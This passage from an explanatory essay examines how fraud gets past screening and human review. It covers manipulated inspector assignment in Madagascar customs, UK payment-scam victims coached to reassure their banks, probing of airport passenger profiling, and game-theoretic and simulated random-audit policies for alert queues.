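After seeing preliminary results, the director general of customs ordered internal audits and suspended the head of IT. Customs also sanctioned several inspectors or pressed them to retire. On November 18, 2017, GasyNet took over the assignment of declarations, using its own software, and excess pairing immediately fell almost to zero.

The manipulation resumed about four months later. The customs system automatically notified GasyNet's software each time a broker registered a declaration. IT staff found a way to switch these notices off for short periods, and brokers in the scheme presumably knew when to file. GasyNet never received the declarations registered at those times, so it could not assign them to inspectors at random. Over the year, 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, or 7.2 percent, bypassed GasyNet in this way.

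Some of these belonged to brokers who happened to file at the wrong moment. But as a group they were riskier than the rest, with an average tax rate of 38 percent compared with 29 percent, and they tended to go to inspectors whom the same brokers had met too often before the reform. The risk system sent only 4 percent of them to the red channel, compared with 17 percent of the others, even though their risk scores were higher. The study does not explain why. Someone may have influenced the choice of channel too, but the data are not enough to tell.

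The bypass was easy to find by comparing GasyNet's list of randomised declarations with the customs list of all cleared declarations. Any declaration that appeared only on the customs list had gone around the system.

An auditor who tested only the declarations GasyNet received would have found hardly any excess pairing and could have truthfully reported that the randomisation worked. Similarly, TD Bank's alert figures could not have shown problems in the payments it left out.

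The comparison works only if the full list is complete and the people under suspicion cannot edit it. It also misses goods that enter without any declaration, because they appear on neither list. The port operator's container records would be a useful third source. Someone also has to act on the result. The manipulation was discovered only in late November 2018, about eight months after it began.

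It is unclear whether the reform saved much money in its first year. Tax per declaration rose in the early months, but the gain did not last. The headline loss of 3 percent before the reform relies on port weights, which were not available in usable form afterwards. Using exporters' prices alone, the estimated loss was 2.3 percent of revenue before the reform and 2.6 percent during it. The scheme involved fewer declarations during the reform but took far more from each. Without the scheme, tax on the withheld declarations that went to suspicious pairs would have been about 130 percent higher. That estimate is very rough and rests on about 460 declarations, but it suggests that judging the reform by the number of suspicious cases would have made it look more successful than it was.

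### Innocent explanations

Chalendard and colleagues infer corruption from the pattern of assignments, how the declarations were treated and what they heard at the port. They did not observe any bribes, so something other than corruption might explain the pattern.

Accounting for familiarity, measured by how many of the broker's declarations the inspector had handled in the previous six months, barely changed the results. An inspector who knows a broker well might reasonably check that broker's papers faster, but familiarity does not explain why the broker's riskier goods kept reaching the same inspector.

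Work schedules could also explain some of the excess pairing, since a broker who always files on Mondays will often get whichever inspector works on Mondays. A second method that allowed for the day of the week gave almost the same share of suspicious declarations, 10.1 percent. Staff shortages can create some excess pairing too, and a small amount appeared among GasyNet's randomised declarations when inspectors went on strike in 2018. But allowing for each inspector's workload did not remove the lenient treatment.

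IT staff might also have steered declarations to inspectors who were incompetent but knew nothing about the scheme. This explanation is harder to rule out, because an incompetent inspector would miss fraud without taking a bribe. The authors therefore compared how the same inspector treated favoured brokers and other brokers, since general incompetence should affect both groups equally. Inspectors might still be weak on particular products, but after allowing for that, the authors still found smaller corrections to declared prices for favoured brokers. The estimates also still showed tax losses, but these were no longer statistically significant.

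Two further tests are more persuasive to my mind than any of these adjustments, because they do not depend on choosing the right controls.

Brokers had little reason to want a friendly inspector for imports that owed no tax or that a trusted-trader scheme exempted from inspection. Suspicious broker-inspector pairs handled none of the untaxed declarations and only 1 percent of the trusted traders'. Excess pairing also disappeared when GasyNet took over assigning inspectors, and returned only among the declarations that bypassed it. Schedules, familiarity and incompetence don't explain this timing, because they would not have changed on those dates.

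The evidence that someone manipulated the assignments is therefore very strong, but the evidence that anyone was paid is weaker. Loyalty to former colleagues could explain some of the leniency, though it is hard to see why IT staff would have gone to such trouble twice without gaining from it. The study cannot show who started the scheme or how the participants divided the gains, whereas prosecutors in the TD Bank cases could list individual bribes.

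### Bribery under random assignment

The method detects only corruption that depends on choosing the inspector. If every inspector took bribes on the same terms, brokers would not need to choose, and the assignments would look random. The World Bank reports an estimate that customs fraud cost Madagascar at least 30 percent of its non-oil customs revenue in 2014. The figures cover different years and places, but a scheme costing 3 percent at the main port was probably a small part of the fraud.

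Bribery was common in Tunisian customs even though software assigned officials at random. For *Corruption Dynamics in International Trade*, Leone, Grubman and Mbarek (2022) paid 18 traders, who do much the same work as Madagascar's brokers, to record their dealings with customs. Fifty-seven percent of the recorded transactions involved a bribe. The average bribe was $719 and the average tax evaded was $1,202. The traders may not have been typical, but they reported payments that the Madagascar data could not show.

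Random assignment may still reduce the damage. Leone and colleagues found that tax evasion rose, and bribes fell, as the same trader and official dealt with each other more often. Repeated dealings seem to build trust, which would help explain why brokers in Toamasina tried so hard to keep the same inspectors. Under random assignment, those relationships form more slowly, especially at a port with many officials.

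Better information also has limited value if inspectors do not want to find fraud. Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020), in *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?*, estimated that GasyNet's valuation advice raised the chance of a fraud finding by 21.7 percentage points across Madagascar's ports, and tax revenue by 5.2 points. In a randomised trial, more detailed comments on risk had a smaller effect. Both kinds of information had less effect on revenue for declarations where the potential tax, and so the potential bribe, was large. When inspectors were told that someone would later review a declaration, they scanned more cargo but found no more fraud. The trial took place around a presidential election, when inspectors may have expected their managers to leave soon, so monitoring might work better when managers' jobs are secure.

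That expectation would have been correct. After a new president took office in 2019, the government replaced the director general and customs weakened the performance contracts, according to the World Bank. Key IT staff kept their jobs. Chalendard and colleagues write that better IT infrastructure eventually ended the manipulation of assignments and that outside randomisation became standard practice. Three of them add, in the World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs*, that the managers behind the reforms had faced strikes, personal threats and intimidation from firms that lost their privileges.

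Customs was still adding controls in October 2026. Officials made a surprise visit to Nosy Be airport that month, and the service was introducing body cameras, according to allAfrica's *Madagascar* (2026). Cameras may deter officers from taking cash in front of travellers, but they would not record a change to the software that assigns cases to officers.

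## Payment scams in which victims are coached to reassure the bank

Brokers at Toamasina apparently got past the human check by choosing a friendly inspector. In some payment scams, the reviewer is honest and asks sensible questions, but a criminal has coached the customer on how to answer. Triage may work as intended, with the software flagging the payment and an employee ringing the customer, but the customer then explains convincingly that nothing is wrong.

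These scams are a form of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks people into sending the money themselves. A bank can detect the use of a stolen card by asking the cardholder whether they made the payment, but an APP victim did make it, so confirming the customer's identity does not expose the fraud. UK victims lost £576.4 million to APP fraud in 2025, 19 percent more than the year before, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association. The number of cases rose 7 percent to 248,070. These totals do not show how many victims misled their banks.

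### Philipp v Barclays

In March 2018 Fiona Philipp, a music teacher, and her husband Robin, a retired doctor, lost £700,000 from her Barclays account. Russen (2021), in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, set out the facts for the High Court. A man on the phone said he worked for the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK financial regulator, and was investigating fraud with the National Crime Agency. He told Dr Philipp that staff at HSBC, the doctor's bank, and at the doctor's investment firm were involved. The couple believed they were moving their savings to safe accounts and helping to catch the culprits.

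The fraudster's story made the banks' precautions look like part of the crime. When HSBC's fraud team contacted Dr Philipp about suspicious activity, the fraudster said the employee was under investigation. HSBC then blocked the account, which was one reason the couple used Mrs Philipp's account at Barclays. Before any money left Barclays, a police officer visited their home and said she believed they were victims of fraud. The fraudster had warned them to expect her, and he listened by phone while they declined to discuss it.

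| March 2018 | Contact with Barclays | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The couple visit a branch to send £400,000 to a company in the United Arab Emirates. Dr Philipp falsely says he has dealt with it before. | The branch accepts the instruction |
| 12 | The payments team speaks to Mrs Philipp by phone | She confirms, and the money leaves |
| 13 | The couple visit another branch to send £300,000 to a second company, and the payments team rings | She confirms, and the money leaves |
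| 16 | Police contact Barclays about the account | Barclays blocks it |
| 19 | Mrs Philipp tries to send another £250,000 | Barclays does not pay |

It is unclear how hard the branch staff tried. Barclays's procedure for payments above £10,000 included a warning that neither a bank nor the police would ask a customer to move money to a safe account, which was almost exactly what was happening to Mrs Philipp. Barclays said its staff had followed the procedure, but she said nobody had asked her the safeguarding questions. The case never reached a trial that could settle this.

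One branch employee recalled that Mrs Philipp was local, that her account had no fraud markers, and that a man claiming to be her husband had come in the day before to ask what the payment would require. Mrs Philipp's lawyer said her husband, Dr Philipp, had not made this visit and suggested that the man might have been the fraudster or an accomplice. If so, the criminals had prepared the bank's reviewer as well as its customer. The branch records show no fraud flag on either payment, so the case is better evidence about the human check than about triage.

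In *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (July 2023), the UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Barclays, after the High Court had dismissed Mrs Philipp's claim and the Court of Appeal had revived it. The Supreme Court held that a bank must promptly carry out a customer's clear instruction and need not consider whether the payment is wise. Courts had held in earlier cases that a bank must not pay if it has reasonable grounds to think that someone acting for the customer is defrauding them, because an agent has no authority to do that. Mrs Philipp gave the instructions herself, so that rule did not apply. A contract could require a bank to refuse such payments, but Mrs Philipp's did not.

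The court let her pursue a narrower claim, that Barclays had been too slow in trying to get the money back. She reported the fraud on March 27, and an email from the bank indicates that it tried to recall the payments on May 31. The justices left it to regulators, government and Parliament to decide who should bear such losses.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* that one limit on the duty to pay concerns reliable information, for example from the police, that someone has deceived the customer. Barclays had blocked Mrs Philipp's account after a tip from the police, a source the fraudster had not prepared. She rang the fraud department to complain and gave an urgent business reason for the third payment, of £250,000, but Barclays kept the block in place and did not send the money.

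### Cover stories that satisfied reviewers

The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against UK financial firms, has described cases in which the bank clearly suspected a scam. One, *DRN-5892698*, concerns a man over 80 who lost £12,013 in July 2024. He thought he was helping to trap a thief inside the Co-operative Bank. The bank held both of his payments and spoke to him in four calls, asking each time whether anyone had coached him or told him to lie, and he said no.

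A scam victim told his bank he was paying for building work, and he could explain the invoices and how he had found the builder. When an adviser asked about an invoice, the scammer, who was listening, apparently cut the call. It sounded to the adviser like a dropped line, and the customer rang back with a persuasive answer. The ombudsman rejected his complaint because the bank had questioned him properly and had reason to believe what he said.

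In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5779387*, the same bank told a customer to bring identification and the paperwork for a recent loan to a branch before it would release £18,770. She had said the loan was for home improvements, and the branch staff found nothing to worry about. The loan was real, but the ombudsman thought she had probably given the lenders the same false purpose. The paperwork therefore seemed to support her story independently, although it was probably based on the same lie.

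Some victims keep paying even after they admit to their bank that they misled it. In September 2024, a Monzo customer told the bank that he had misled it in earlier calls and now assumed he was the victim of a scam. Monzo replied that this was certainly a scam. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6009864*, he told the scammer about the call, and she talked him into continuing. He then made four more payments totalling £34,700.

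### How one false answer affects both stages

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5645093* describes how an 85-year-old company director lost almost £200,000. In September 2023 the payment firm Revolut flagged a £24,500 transfer he was making and asked him to choose its purpose from a list. He selected "goods and services", although the list also included "safe account", which was much closer to where he believed the money was going. The software then warned him about suspiciously low prices and unfamiliar sellers. The same thing happened with two later transfers.

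Revolut already had good reasons for concern. The payment far exceeded the limits he had told it to expect, and money had just arrived from several outside accounts. His answer didn't change either fact, but because of it Revolut showed him a milder warning and no employee spoke to him. Banks can also use such answers to calculate risk scores, so a lie may get a flagged payment rated as low-risk.

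Suppose a bank flags 1,000 payments, 100 of which are scams, and asks customers what each payment is for. All 900 honest customers give a harmless answer. So do 30 of the victims, while the other 70 say something that exposes the scam. Of the 930 payments with a harmless answer, 30 are scams, so a harmless answer lowers the chance that a payment is a scam from 10 percent to about 3 percent.

Now suppose criminals coach more of the victims, and 90 of them give a harmless answer. The risk after such an answer is 90 in 990, or 9 percent, hardly lower than before the bank asked. A model built on the earlier data would still estimate it at 3 percent. If an employee then asked the same question by phone, and the bank counted the reply as new evidence of equal strength, its estimate would fall to about 1 percent. But a coached customer repeats the same story, so the true risk would still be about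 9 percent.

The lie can lower both factors in the detection formula given earlier, so that fewer scams reach an employee and employees clear more of those that do. An AI agent that relied on the customer's written explanation would have the same problem.

The ombudsman in the Revolut case wrote that the firm should have asked about the incoming transfers, explained how criminals impersonate the regulator, and requested invoices if it had doubts, rather than taking the customer's first answers at face value. The ombudsman ordered a refund of £193,850, less a small sum already recovered. Revolut objected that other banks had questioned the customer without success. The ombudsman called the case finely balanced but pointed out that each of those banks could see only transfers to his own account, while Revolut could see the whole pattern.

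That criticism of Revolut seems fair, though nobody can know whether the questions would have worked. Even a warning that matches the scam does not always stop the payment. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4651303*, Revolut argued that a customer had truthfully chosen the safe-account option, seen the matching warning and paid anyway.

### Whether warnings, calls and delays stop scams

Ombudsman decisions are a poor guide to how often intervention works, because they mostly concern people who lost money. Phone calls from the bank probably work better on victims who have had less coaching. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5165546* concerns a woman who clicked past a general warning and sent £15,900. The ombudsman thought a live conversation would probably have exposed the scam, because there was no sign that she had a detailed cover story.

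The best evidence for human intervention comes from the Banking Protocol, a scheme that trains branch staff to spot possible victims and call the police. UK Finance credits it with preventing £58.8 million in losses in 2025 from 12,034 emergency calls, or nearly £4,900 per call. The total is about a tenth of what victims lost to APP fraud that year. Some of those customers might have changed their minds anyway, and others may have paid later through another bank, as the Philipps did after HSBC blocked them.

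Trends in scam types also suggest that warnings help with some scams more than others. In one group, the victim means to pay someone legitimate, but a criminal redirects the money. A bank can often catch this by comparing the name the customer typed with the name on the account. Such scams made up over half of APP losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025. UK Finance includes impersonation of banks and the police in this group, and losses from that impersonation were at their lowest since 2020.

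In the other group, the victim pays the intended recipient, such as a fake investment firm, so a name check finds no mismatch. Losses from these scams rose 35 percent in 2025 to £437 million. UK Finance says people who trust the recipient are likely to ignore warnings, and the first payments are often too small to look unusual. The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it, because criminals may have changed methods for other reasons, and some of the investment and romance scams that banks confirmed in 2025 had started years earlier.

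Delaying a payment gives the customer time to think, but the criminal can keep talking to them during the delay. The Co-operative Bank delayed at least one of the elderly man's payments by 24 hours, and he asked it to hurry. The ombudsman doubted that more time would have helped, because the scammer had told the man to keep the matter secret. Delay is more useful if someone else can reach the victim. A close friend told Dr Philipp that it was a scam, but only on March 21, eight days after the second payment left. The couple accepted this five days later, on the police officer's third visit.

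### Who should bear the loss

Under an earlier voluntary code, a bank could refuse to reimburse a customer who had ignored an effective warning. The Co-operative Bank relied partly on this exception. The exception gave banks a reason to issue good warnings, but it could also let them avoid reimbursing customers whom the warnings had failed to protect.

Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of APP fraud up to £85,000, with a £100 excess. The sending and receiving firms share the cost, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) explains. Both now have a stronger reason to stop the payment. The rules cover domestic transfers only, so they would not have helped Mrs Philipp.

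The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88 percent of the money lost in claims that qualified. About 301,500 of 438,300 claims qualified. But across all APP fraud, which includes payments outside the rules, banks returned £354.3 million in 2025, according to a Reuters report by Seers, or about 61 percent of that year's losses.

It is harder to tell whether the rules have reduced fraud. An independent review by the consultancy Frontier Economics found that they brought net benefits in their first year, including a £73 million fall in losses compared with part of 2023. UK Finance disputes this, citing its own figures and arguing that data organised by payment date are incomplete. Such data miss recent scams that victims have not yet discovered, which makes a new rule look more effective than it is. But UK Finance counts losses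 when a bank confirms the fraud, so its 2025 total includes payments from before the rules began, and neither figure isolates the rules' effect.

Banks also argue that they are the only sector that has to pay, although 66 percent of cases begin online and another 17 percent through phone networks. This is a good reason to make technology and telecoms companies contribute, but a weaker one to exempt banks, since a bank can still stop a scam that started elsewhere.

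Another worry is that people will take less care if they expect a refund. The regulator sees no sign of this, and firms have rejected only 3 percent of claims because the customer was careless. That low rate is reassuring but indirect evidence, since people could become somewhat less careful without being careless enough to lose the refund.

Stronger incentives to intervene also mean more delays for honest customers. In the example above, holding all 1,000 flagged payments would delay 900 legitimate ones. The regulator's dashboard tracks claims and refunds but not the honest payments that banks held up. Intervention can be unpleasant for customers even when the bank's suspicion is reasonable. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5922437*, Halifax called the police to a branch, but the customer still wanted to pay. He later complained that the bank had failed to protect him and had humiliated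 him in front of other customers.

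## Probing a screen, and the case for random checks

A criminal who wants to avoid being questioned has to learn what triage flags. One way is probing, which means sending small or harmless cases through a screen to see what happens to them. Some of the earlier cases contain elements of this. A thief could learn from Medicare's rejections which patients' names to drop, and launderers saw which banks closed their accounts. But court records seldom show how much a criminal learned from each attempt, so most of the careful work on probing is theoretical. Much of that work is about the same remedy, which is to choose some cases for review at random.

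### Airport passenger profiling

In 1999 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which compared passengers with a secret profile of likely terrorists. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued in *Carnival Booth* that this made airports less secure than choosing passengers at random would. They wrote the paper for a university course, and the journal First Monday published it that October. They had to piece together how CAPS worked from news reports, interviews and official documents.

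By their account, CAPS calculated a threat index for each passenger at check-in and flagged those with the highest scores on each flight, between 3 and 8 percent. It also flagged a few people at random, because a White House commission did not want the system to single out any one group. Everyone else went through a metal detector and answered basic questions.

The FAA kept the profile secret so that nobody could deliberately avoid matching it. But flagged passengers could usually tell, because staff unpacked their hand luggage, questioned them or sent them to a separate queue. Each trip therefore gave a traveller some evidence of whether he or she matched the profile. A terrorist group could avoid being flagged without knowing what was in the profile, as long as it knew which of its members did not match it.

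Suppose an airport has enough staff to search 8 percent of passengers thoroughly. If it picks them all at random, everyone faces an 8 percent chance on every trip, whatever happened on earlier ones. If it picks 6 percent by profile and 2 percent at random, it does the same number of searches, but someone known to be outside the profile faces only a 2 percent chance.

Chakrabarti and Strauss then estimated how often each system would catch an armed attacker. For illustration, they assumed that a thorough search finds the weapon 75 percent of the time and standard screening 25 percent of the time.

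| System | Attackers caught |
|---|---|
| 8% searched at random | 29% |
| 6% by profile and 2% at random, attacker known to be outside the profile | 26% |
| 8% searched at random, standard screening improved from 25% to 40% | 43% |

The gap between the first two rows is only three percentage points (the paper gives it as four), because standard screening accounts for most of the catches. The paper mainly recommends improving the check that everyone passes through, which would help far more than changing who gets the extra search.

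The profile does worse than chance only if it flags the attacker less than 6 percent of the time. Against an attacker who has not tested it, the profile could do much better. If it would flag them 40 percent of the time, for example, the same formula gives a 46 percent chance of catching them.

Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated 7,000 attacks for each of several versions of the system to see how quickly testing would remove this advantage. The real threat scores were secret, so they tried a range of bell-shaped distributions, with profiles from moderately to very accurate. In all of them, a few uneventful trips were enough to make the profile worse than random selection.

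They found it striking that the profile's accuracy made so little difference. But they measured only the risk to the person the group finally sent, and accuracy also affects how many people the group must try. By a rough calculation from their distributions, about 70 percent of attackers would score too low for the less accurate profile to flag, but only about 17 percent would escape the more accurate one. A small group facing the more accurate profile might therefore have nobody suitable to send.

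The argument also assumes that the group has the money and patience to test the system, that the profile stays much the same between trips, and that an unarmed traveller risks nothing by being searched. Chakrabarti and Strauss thought terrorists were already probing the system, because the September 11 hijackers had taken practice flights. They also noted that CAPS had failed to flag the luggage of 10 of the 19 hijackers.

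That figure implies that CAPS flagged the other nine, nearly half of the hijackers, compared with at most about 8 percent of ordinary passengers. If the group had sent only people who did not match the profile, CAPS should have flagged very few of them. The hijackers may not have cared, since a flag then affected only checked luggage, and practice flights had other uses. The attack is therefore weak evidence that probing worked, and it suggests that the profile contained some real information.

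### Lone attackers, groups and disposable accounts

Chakrabarti and Strauss conceded that even a crude profile could probably flag many terrorists acting alone. A lone terrorist who is flagged has nobody else to send, but a group can probe the screen to find one member who gets through.

In financial crime, even one person can have this advantage, because banks and insurers screen accounts and companies, and one organiser can control many of them, as in the Medicare and TD cases. If a bank closes one account, the organiser loses only that account and learns something about the bank's screening.

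How much probing a criminal can do therefore depends partly on how easily they can replace what they lose. Making it harder to open an account or buy an enrolled supplier can reduce probing even if it doesn't improve triage. Sparrow's proposal to treat one bad claim as evidence about everything else from the same source can also reduce it, because a criminal whose test failed would then lose much more than one claim.

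Another defence is to hide who was selected. Chakrabarti and Strauss suggested sending flagged passengers' checked bags through a more detailed scanner, out of their owners' sight. They admitted that this would be much harder for hand luggage and for the passengers themselves. They also pointed out that a weapons scanner is hard to test, because the tester has to bring a weapon and faces arrest if it is detected.

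A bank can review a payment without the customer noticing, but the customer will notice if the bank refuses to send it. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026), a theoretical study of money-laundering controls, models launderers who treat each frozen account as information about the detection threshold and adjust their behaviour, though adjusting has some downside for them. The study does not document what real launderers do, but banks do face the dilemma it describes. A bank that waits before acting reveals less about its screening but lets more criminal money through, as TD did when it took months to close accounts.

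### Square-root sampling

Random selection seems wasteful because it ignores what the authorities know about risk. In *Strong profiling not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, the computer scientist William Press calculated how much weight risk estimates should get. He imagined a population containing one offender and assumed that the authorities know each person's probability of being that offender. Officers at a checkpoint keep choosing people to check until they find the offender. They keep no record of whom they have cleared, so they may check the same innocent person many times.

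If a person receives a share *q* of all checks, it takes 1/*q* checks on average to reach them. Weighting this by each person's probability *p* of being the offender gives the average length of the search:

expected checks = sum of *p*/*q* over everyone in the population

This total is lowest when each person's share of the checks is proportional to the square root of their risk. Someone 100 times as likely to be the offender should get 10 times as many checks.

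For example, if 10 people in a population of 1,000 are each 100 times as likely to be the offender as any of the other 990, there is about a 50 percent chance that the offender is one of the 10.

| How officers share out the checks | Checks needed if the offender is high-risk | Checks needed if the offender is low-risk | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to risk | 20 | 1,990 | 1,000 |
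| By the square root of risk | 109 | 1,090 | 597 |

Checking people in proportion to their risk is no better on average than ignoring risk. It finds a high-risk offender very quickly, but if the offender is low-risk, officers spend half their checks on the same 10 innocent people.

In Press's model, profiling beats equal checks when checks rise with risk but less than proportionally, and it does worse only when they rise more than proportionally. He described his result more strongly in an AFP interview carried by Dawn, saying that any profiling at all "quickly becomes less effective than random sampling", which his model does not support.

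The result also depends on the offender coming back until officers find them. If the offender passes the checkpoint once, and officers can check only one person in the whole population, proportional profiling has about a 2.5 percent chance of catching them in this example, compared with 0.5 percent for the square-root rule and 0.1 percent for equal checks. Proportional profiling is therefore the best of the three against a single attempt by someone who cannot change their risk score.

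Banks, however, can record which customers they have reviewed. If officers in the example could work down a list, starting with the riskiest people and checking each person once, they would need only about 254 checks on average. But an account may pass to someone else after the customer is cleared, so banks still have to repeat some checks.

Press also considered checks that sometimes fail to recognise the offender. If a check on one kind of person is only a quarter as likely to succeed as usual, that kind of person should get twice as many checks, other things being equal. Those checks are the least productive, but an offender in that group would otherwise be the hardest to find. By the same reasoning, a kind of payment that reviewers often wrongly clear should get more reviews. Managers who judge categories by how many crimes reviewers find in them would probably cut those reviews instead.

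Press told AFP that he knew nobody who thought such a system could work in practice. It also needs risk estimates that stay accurate. A group that recruits people with low scores makes those scores inaccurate, so the square-root rule does not solve the problem that Chakrabarti and Strauss described.

### Whom spot checks deter

After a man tried to blow up a flight to Detroit on Christmas Day 2009, the US Transportation Security Administration said it was relying on unpredictable screening, with different checks for different passengers. In *Fighting Terror with Uncertainty*, the computer security researcher Matt Blaze objected that this could help terrorists. He accepted that spot checks work against tax cheats, smugglers and people who travel without a ticket. Inspectors catch only a few of them, but the penalty is high enough to discourage many others.

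Blaze argued that a group with plenty of suicide bombers does not respond this way, because it can prepare them all for the weakest check and expect some to get through. If the authorities catch one, they might have to halt all flights because others may have passed the weaker check. That would give the group much of the disruption it wanted. Blaze preferred reliable checks on everyone, aimed at the objects that could bring down an aircraft.

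This is an objection to using random checks instead of universal ones, not a defence of profiling. Chakrabarti and Strauss also wanted better screening for everyone. But banks and customs services have to choose which cases a person examines.

Most fraudsters and smugglers want money and would rather not be caught, so they are among the people Blaze thought spot checks could deter. But the person caught may not be the one who decided to commit the crime. The smugglers in El Paso used drivers who knew nothing about the drugs, and the Medicare group allegedly installed nominee owners. If a random check catches a driver or nominee owner, the organiser loses a load or a company but may stay free. The check deters the organiser much less unless investigators can trace the crime back to them.

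*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) reports a field trial in Rajasthan, India, in which police either rotated sobriety checkpoints among three locations or kept them at the best one. Rotating the checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17 percent and night-time deaths by 25 percent. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect, and the data showed that drivers learned where the checkpoints were and responded. Rotation therefore worked better than staying at the best location, even though the other two locations were worse.

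*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) studied vendors in Chile who were selling fish illegally. Inspectors visited them on different schedules, and mystery shoppers recorded what the vendors sold. Predictable visits worked less well than unpredictable ones. Very frequent visits also worked less well, because vendors learned faster how to get around them. An earlier version (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2019) reported that giving consumers information achieved two-thirds of the gains of the best inspection schedule.

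The result for frequent visits suggests that more random checks are not always better, because people learn from the checks they can see. This should matter less for a bank that quietly reviews payments than for an inspector who visits a market stall.

### Inspection games

Game theorists have studied this kind of conflict since the Cold War. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) defines an inspection game as one in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is obeying a rule that they would gain by breaking. According to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), Dresher and Kuhn began with secret violations of arms-reduction treaties, and Thomas and Nisgav later applied the idea to customs patrol boats and a smuggler. In the typical solution, both sides choose partly at random.

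For example, a bank has two equally long queues of alerts, A and B, and enough staff to inspect one of them. A crime hidden in queue A is worth 100 to the attacker, and one hidden in queue B is worth 60. Inspecting a queue always catches the crime in it, and then the attacker gets nothing. The attacker knows how often the bank inspects each queue but not which one it will inspect today.

| How often the bank inspects A | Average gain from A | Average gain from B | Attacker's best result |
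|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 80% of the time | 20 | 48 | 48 |
| 62.5% of the time | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 50% of the time (a fair coin) | 50 | 30 | 50 |

Always inspecting the more valuable queue is the worst of these policies, because the attacker uses the other one. Tossing a fair coin is better, but the attacker still gains more from queue A than from queue B. The best policy makes both queues worth the same to the attacker. If the bank inspects A with probability *p*, the attacker gains 100(1 − *p*) from A and 60*p* from B, and these are equal when *p* is 0.625.

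The bank could publish that percentage without making itself worse off, as long as it kept each day's choice secret. An attacker who probed the queues a thousand times could learn only that the bank inspects A 62.5 percent of the time. A secret threshold is much more fragile, because someone who discovers it can stay below it every time.

Early inspection games usually assumed that an inspection always catches the violator. *Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games* (2019) describes later versions that allow for false alarms and missed violations. Suppose that reviewers in the example catch only 80 percent of the crimes they inspect in queue A but all of those they inspect in queue B. The bank should then inspect A about 71 percent of the time, up from 62.5 percent, and the attacker's best result rises to about 43. In Press's model, too, checks should be more frequent when they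 are less reliable.

Penalties can deter attackers more than a better choice of which queue to inspect. If a caught attacker loses 100 as well as the proceeds, the bank should inspect A about 56 percent of the time. The attacker then loses 11 on average from either crime, so a sensible criminal would not try. But this works only if the person who chose where to attack bears the penalty, which brings back the problem of nominee owners and unwitting drivers.

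Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, applied similar reasoning to benefits and loans, where software could flag a limited number of applications for people to audit. One of their examples is a US benefit programme for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. Applicants know how likely an audit is and lie if it pays:

gain from a false claim = payment − (chance of audit × penalty)

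Suppose one false claim would bring in $100 and another $60, and the penalty for each is $200. To hold the average gain from either lie to $20, the agency should audit 40 percent of the larger claims and 20 percent of the smaller ones. It need not audit claims worth less than $20. Some people would still lie, and Das and colleagues weigh the resulting losses against the cost of more audits.

They also found that, under their assumptions, an agency would do no better by changing its audit rates after seeing each week's claims than by keeping them fixed. One of those assumptions is that the agency already knows what each false claim is worth. A bank may have little idea how much a new laundering method earns until someone uncovers it, so it could set its audit rates badly.

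In these games, chance decides which cases get a review. In Madagascar's customs reform, it decided only who did the reviewing.

### Simulated alert queues

Real queues change from hour to hour, and attackers can plan ahead. Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, simulated this as a repeated game. In each half-hour period, honest activity produces some false alerts. The attacker looks at the queue and chooses attacks, which add more alerts. Investigators do not have time to open every alert, so they then choose which ones to open.

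Tong and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker much more information than a real criminal would have. The attacker knows which alerts are waiting, which ones investigators opened in the past and the probabilities they use to choose, but not which alerts they will open this time. The investigators see only how many alerts of each type are waiting. If the rest of the model is right, a policy that works against this attacker should work at least as well in practice.

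There are far too many possible policies to compare them all, so the researchers had the computer build up a short list for each side:

1. It starts with a simple policy for the attacker and one for the investigators.
2. It works out the best random mix of the policies found so far, for each side.
3. It trains a neural network by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to find a new policy that does well against the opponent's current mix.
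4. It adds the new policies to the lists and repeats the process until neither side can improve much.

In their experiments this took fewer than 15 rounds. The resulting policy for the investigators still involves chance but also responds to the current state of the queue.

The fraud test used 284,807 credit card transactions, of which fewer than 500 were fraudulent. The researchers sorted the frauds into six types and trained a detector that caught more than 90 percent of fraud in the test data. Three types of alert came only from fraud, so investigators would always open those. The game covered the other three, which produced on average 10, 47 and 39 false alerts per period, while investigators could open between 10 and 30 alerts.

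The learned policy typically reduced losses by at least 25 percent compared with the alternatives. Two of these, GAIN and RIO, were earlier methods also based on game theory. In some settings they did worse than a uniform policy, which divides the investigators' time equally among the types of alert. Tong and colleagues think this is because GAIN and RIO plan for one period at a time, whereas the attacker can adapt over many.

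With time for 20 reviews, the uniform policy would open about two-thirds of the alerts of the rarest type but only a seventh of those of the most common type. It therefore reviews rare types at a higher rate than a random sample of all alerts would, which may partly explain why it did well.

In a second test, on attacks against a computer network, the learned policy did about 50 percent better than the uniform one. The uniform policy did much better than following the fixed priorities built into Suricata, a widely available intrusion-detection program. A fixed ranking lets the attacker choose attacks whose alerts always stay at the bottom of the queue. Many banks also work through alerts from the highest score down, so the comparison with fixed priorities may be the most relevant for them.

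When the attacker went for the most valuable fraud it could afford, RIO's losses were 8 to 13 percent lower than the learned policy's. A policy prepared for a very skilled opponent can therefore do worse against a careless one. But a clever attacker could make RIO nearly 18 percent worse, and an institution usually does not know which kind of attacker it faces.

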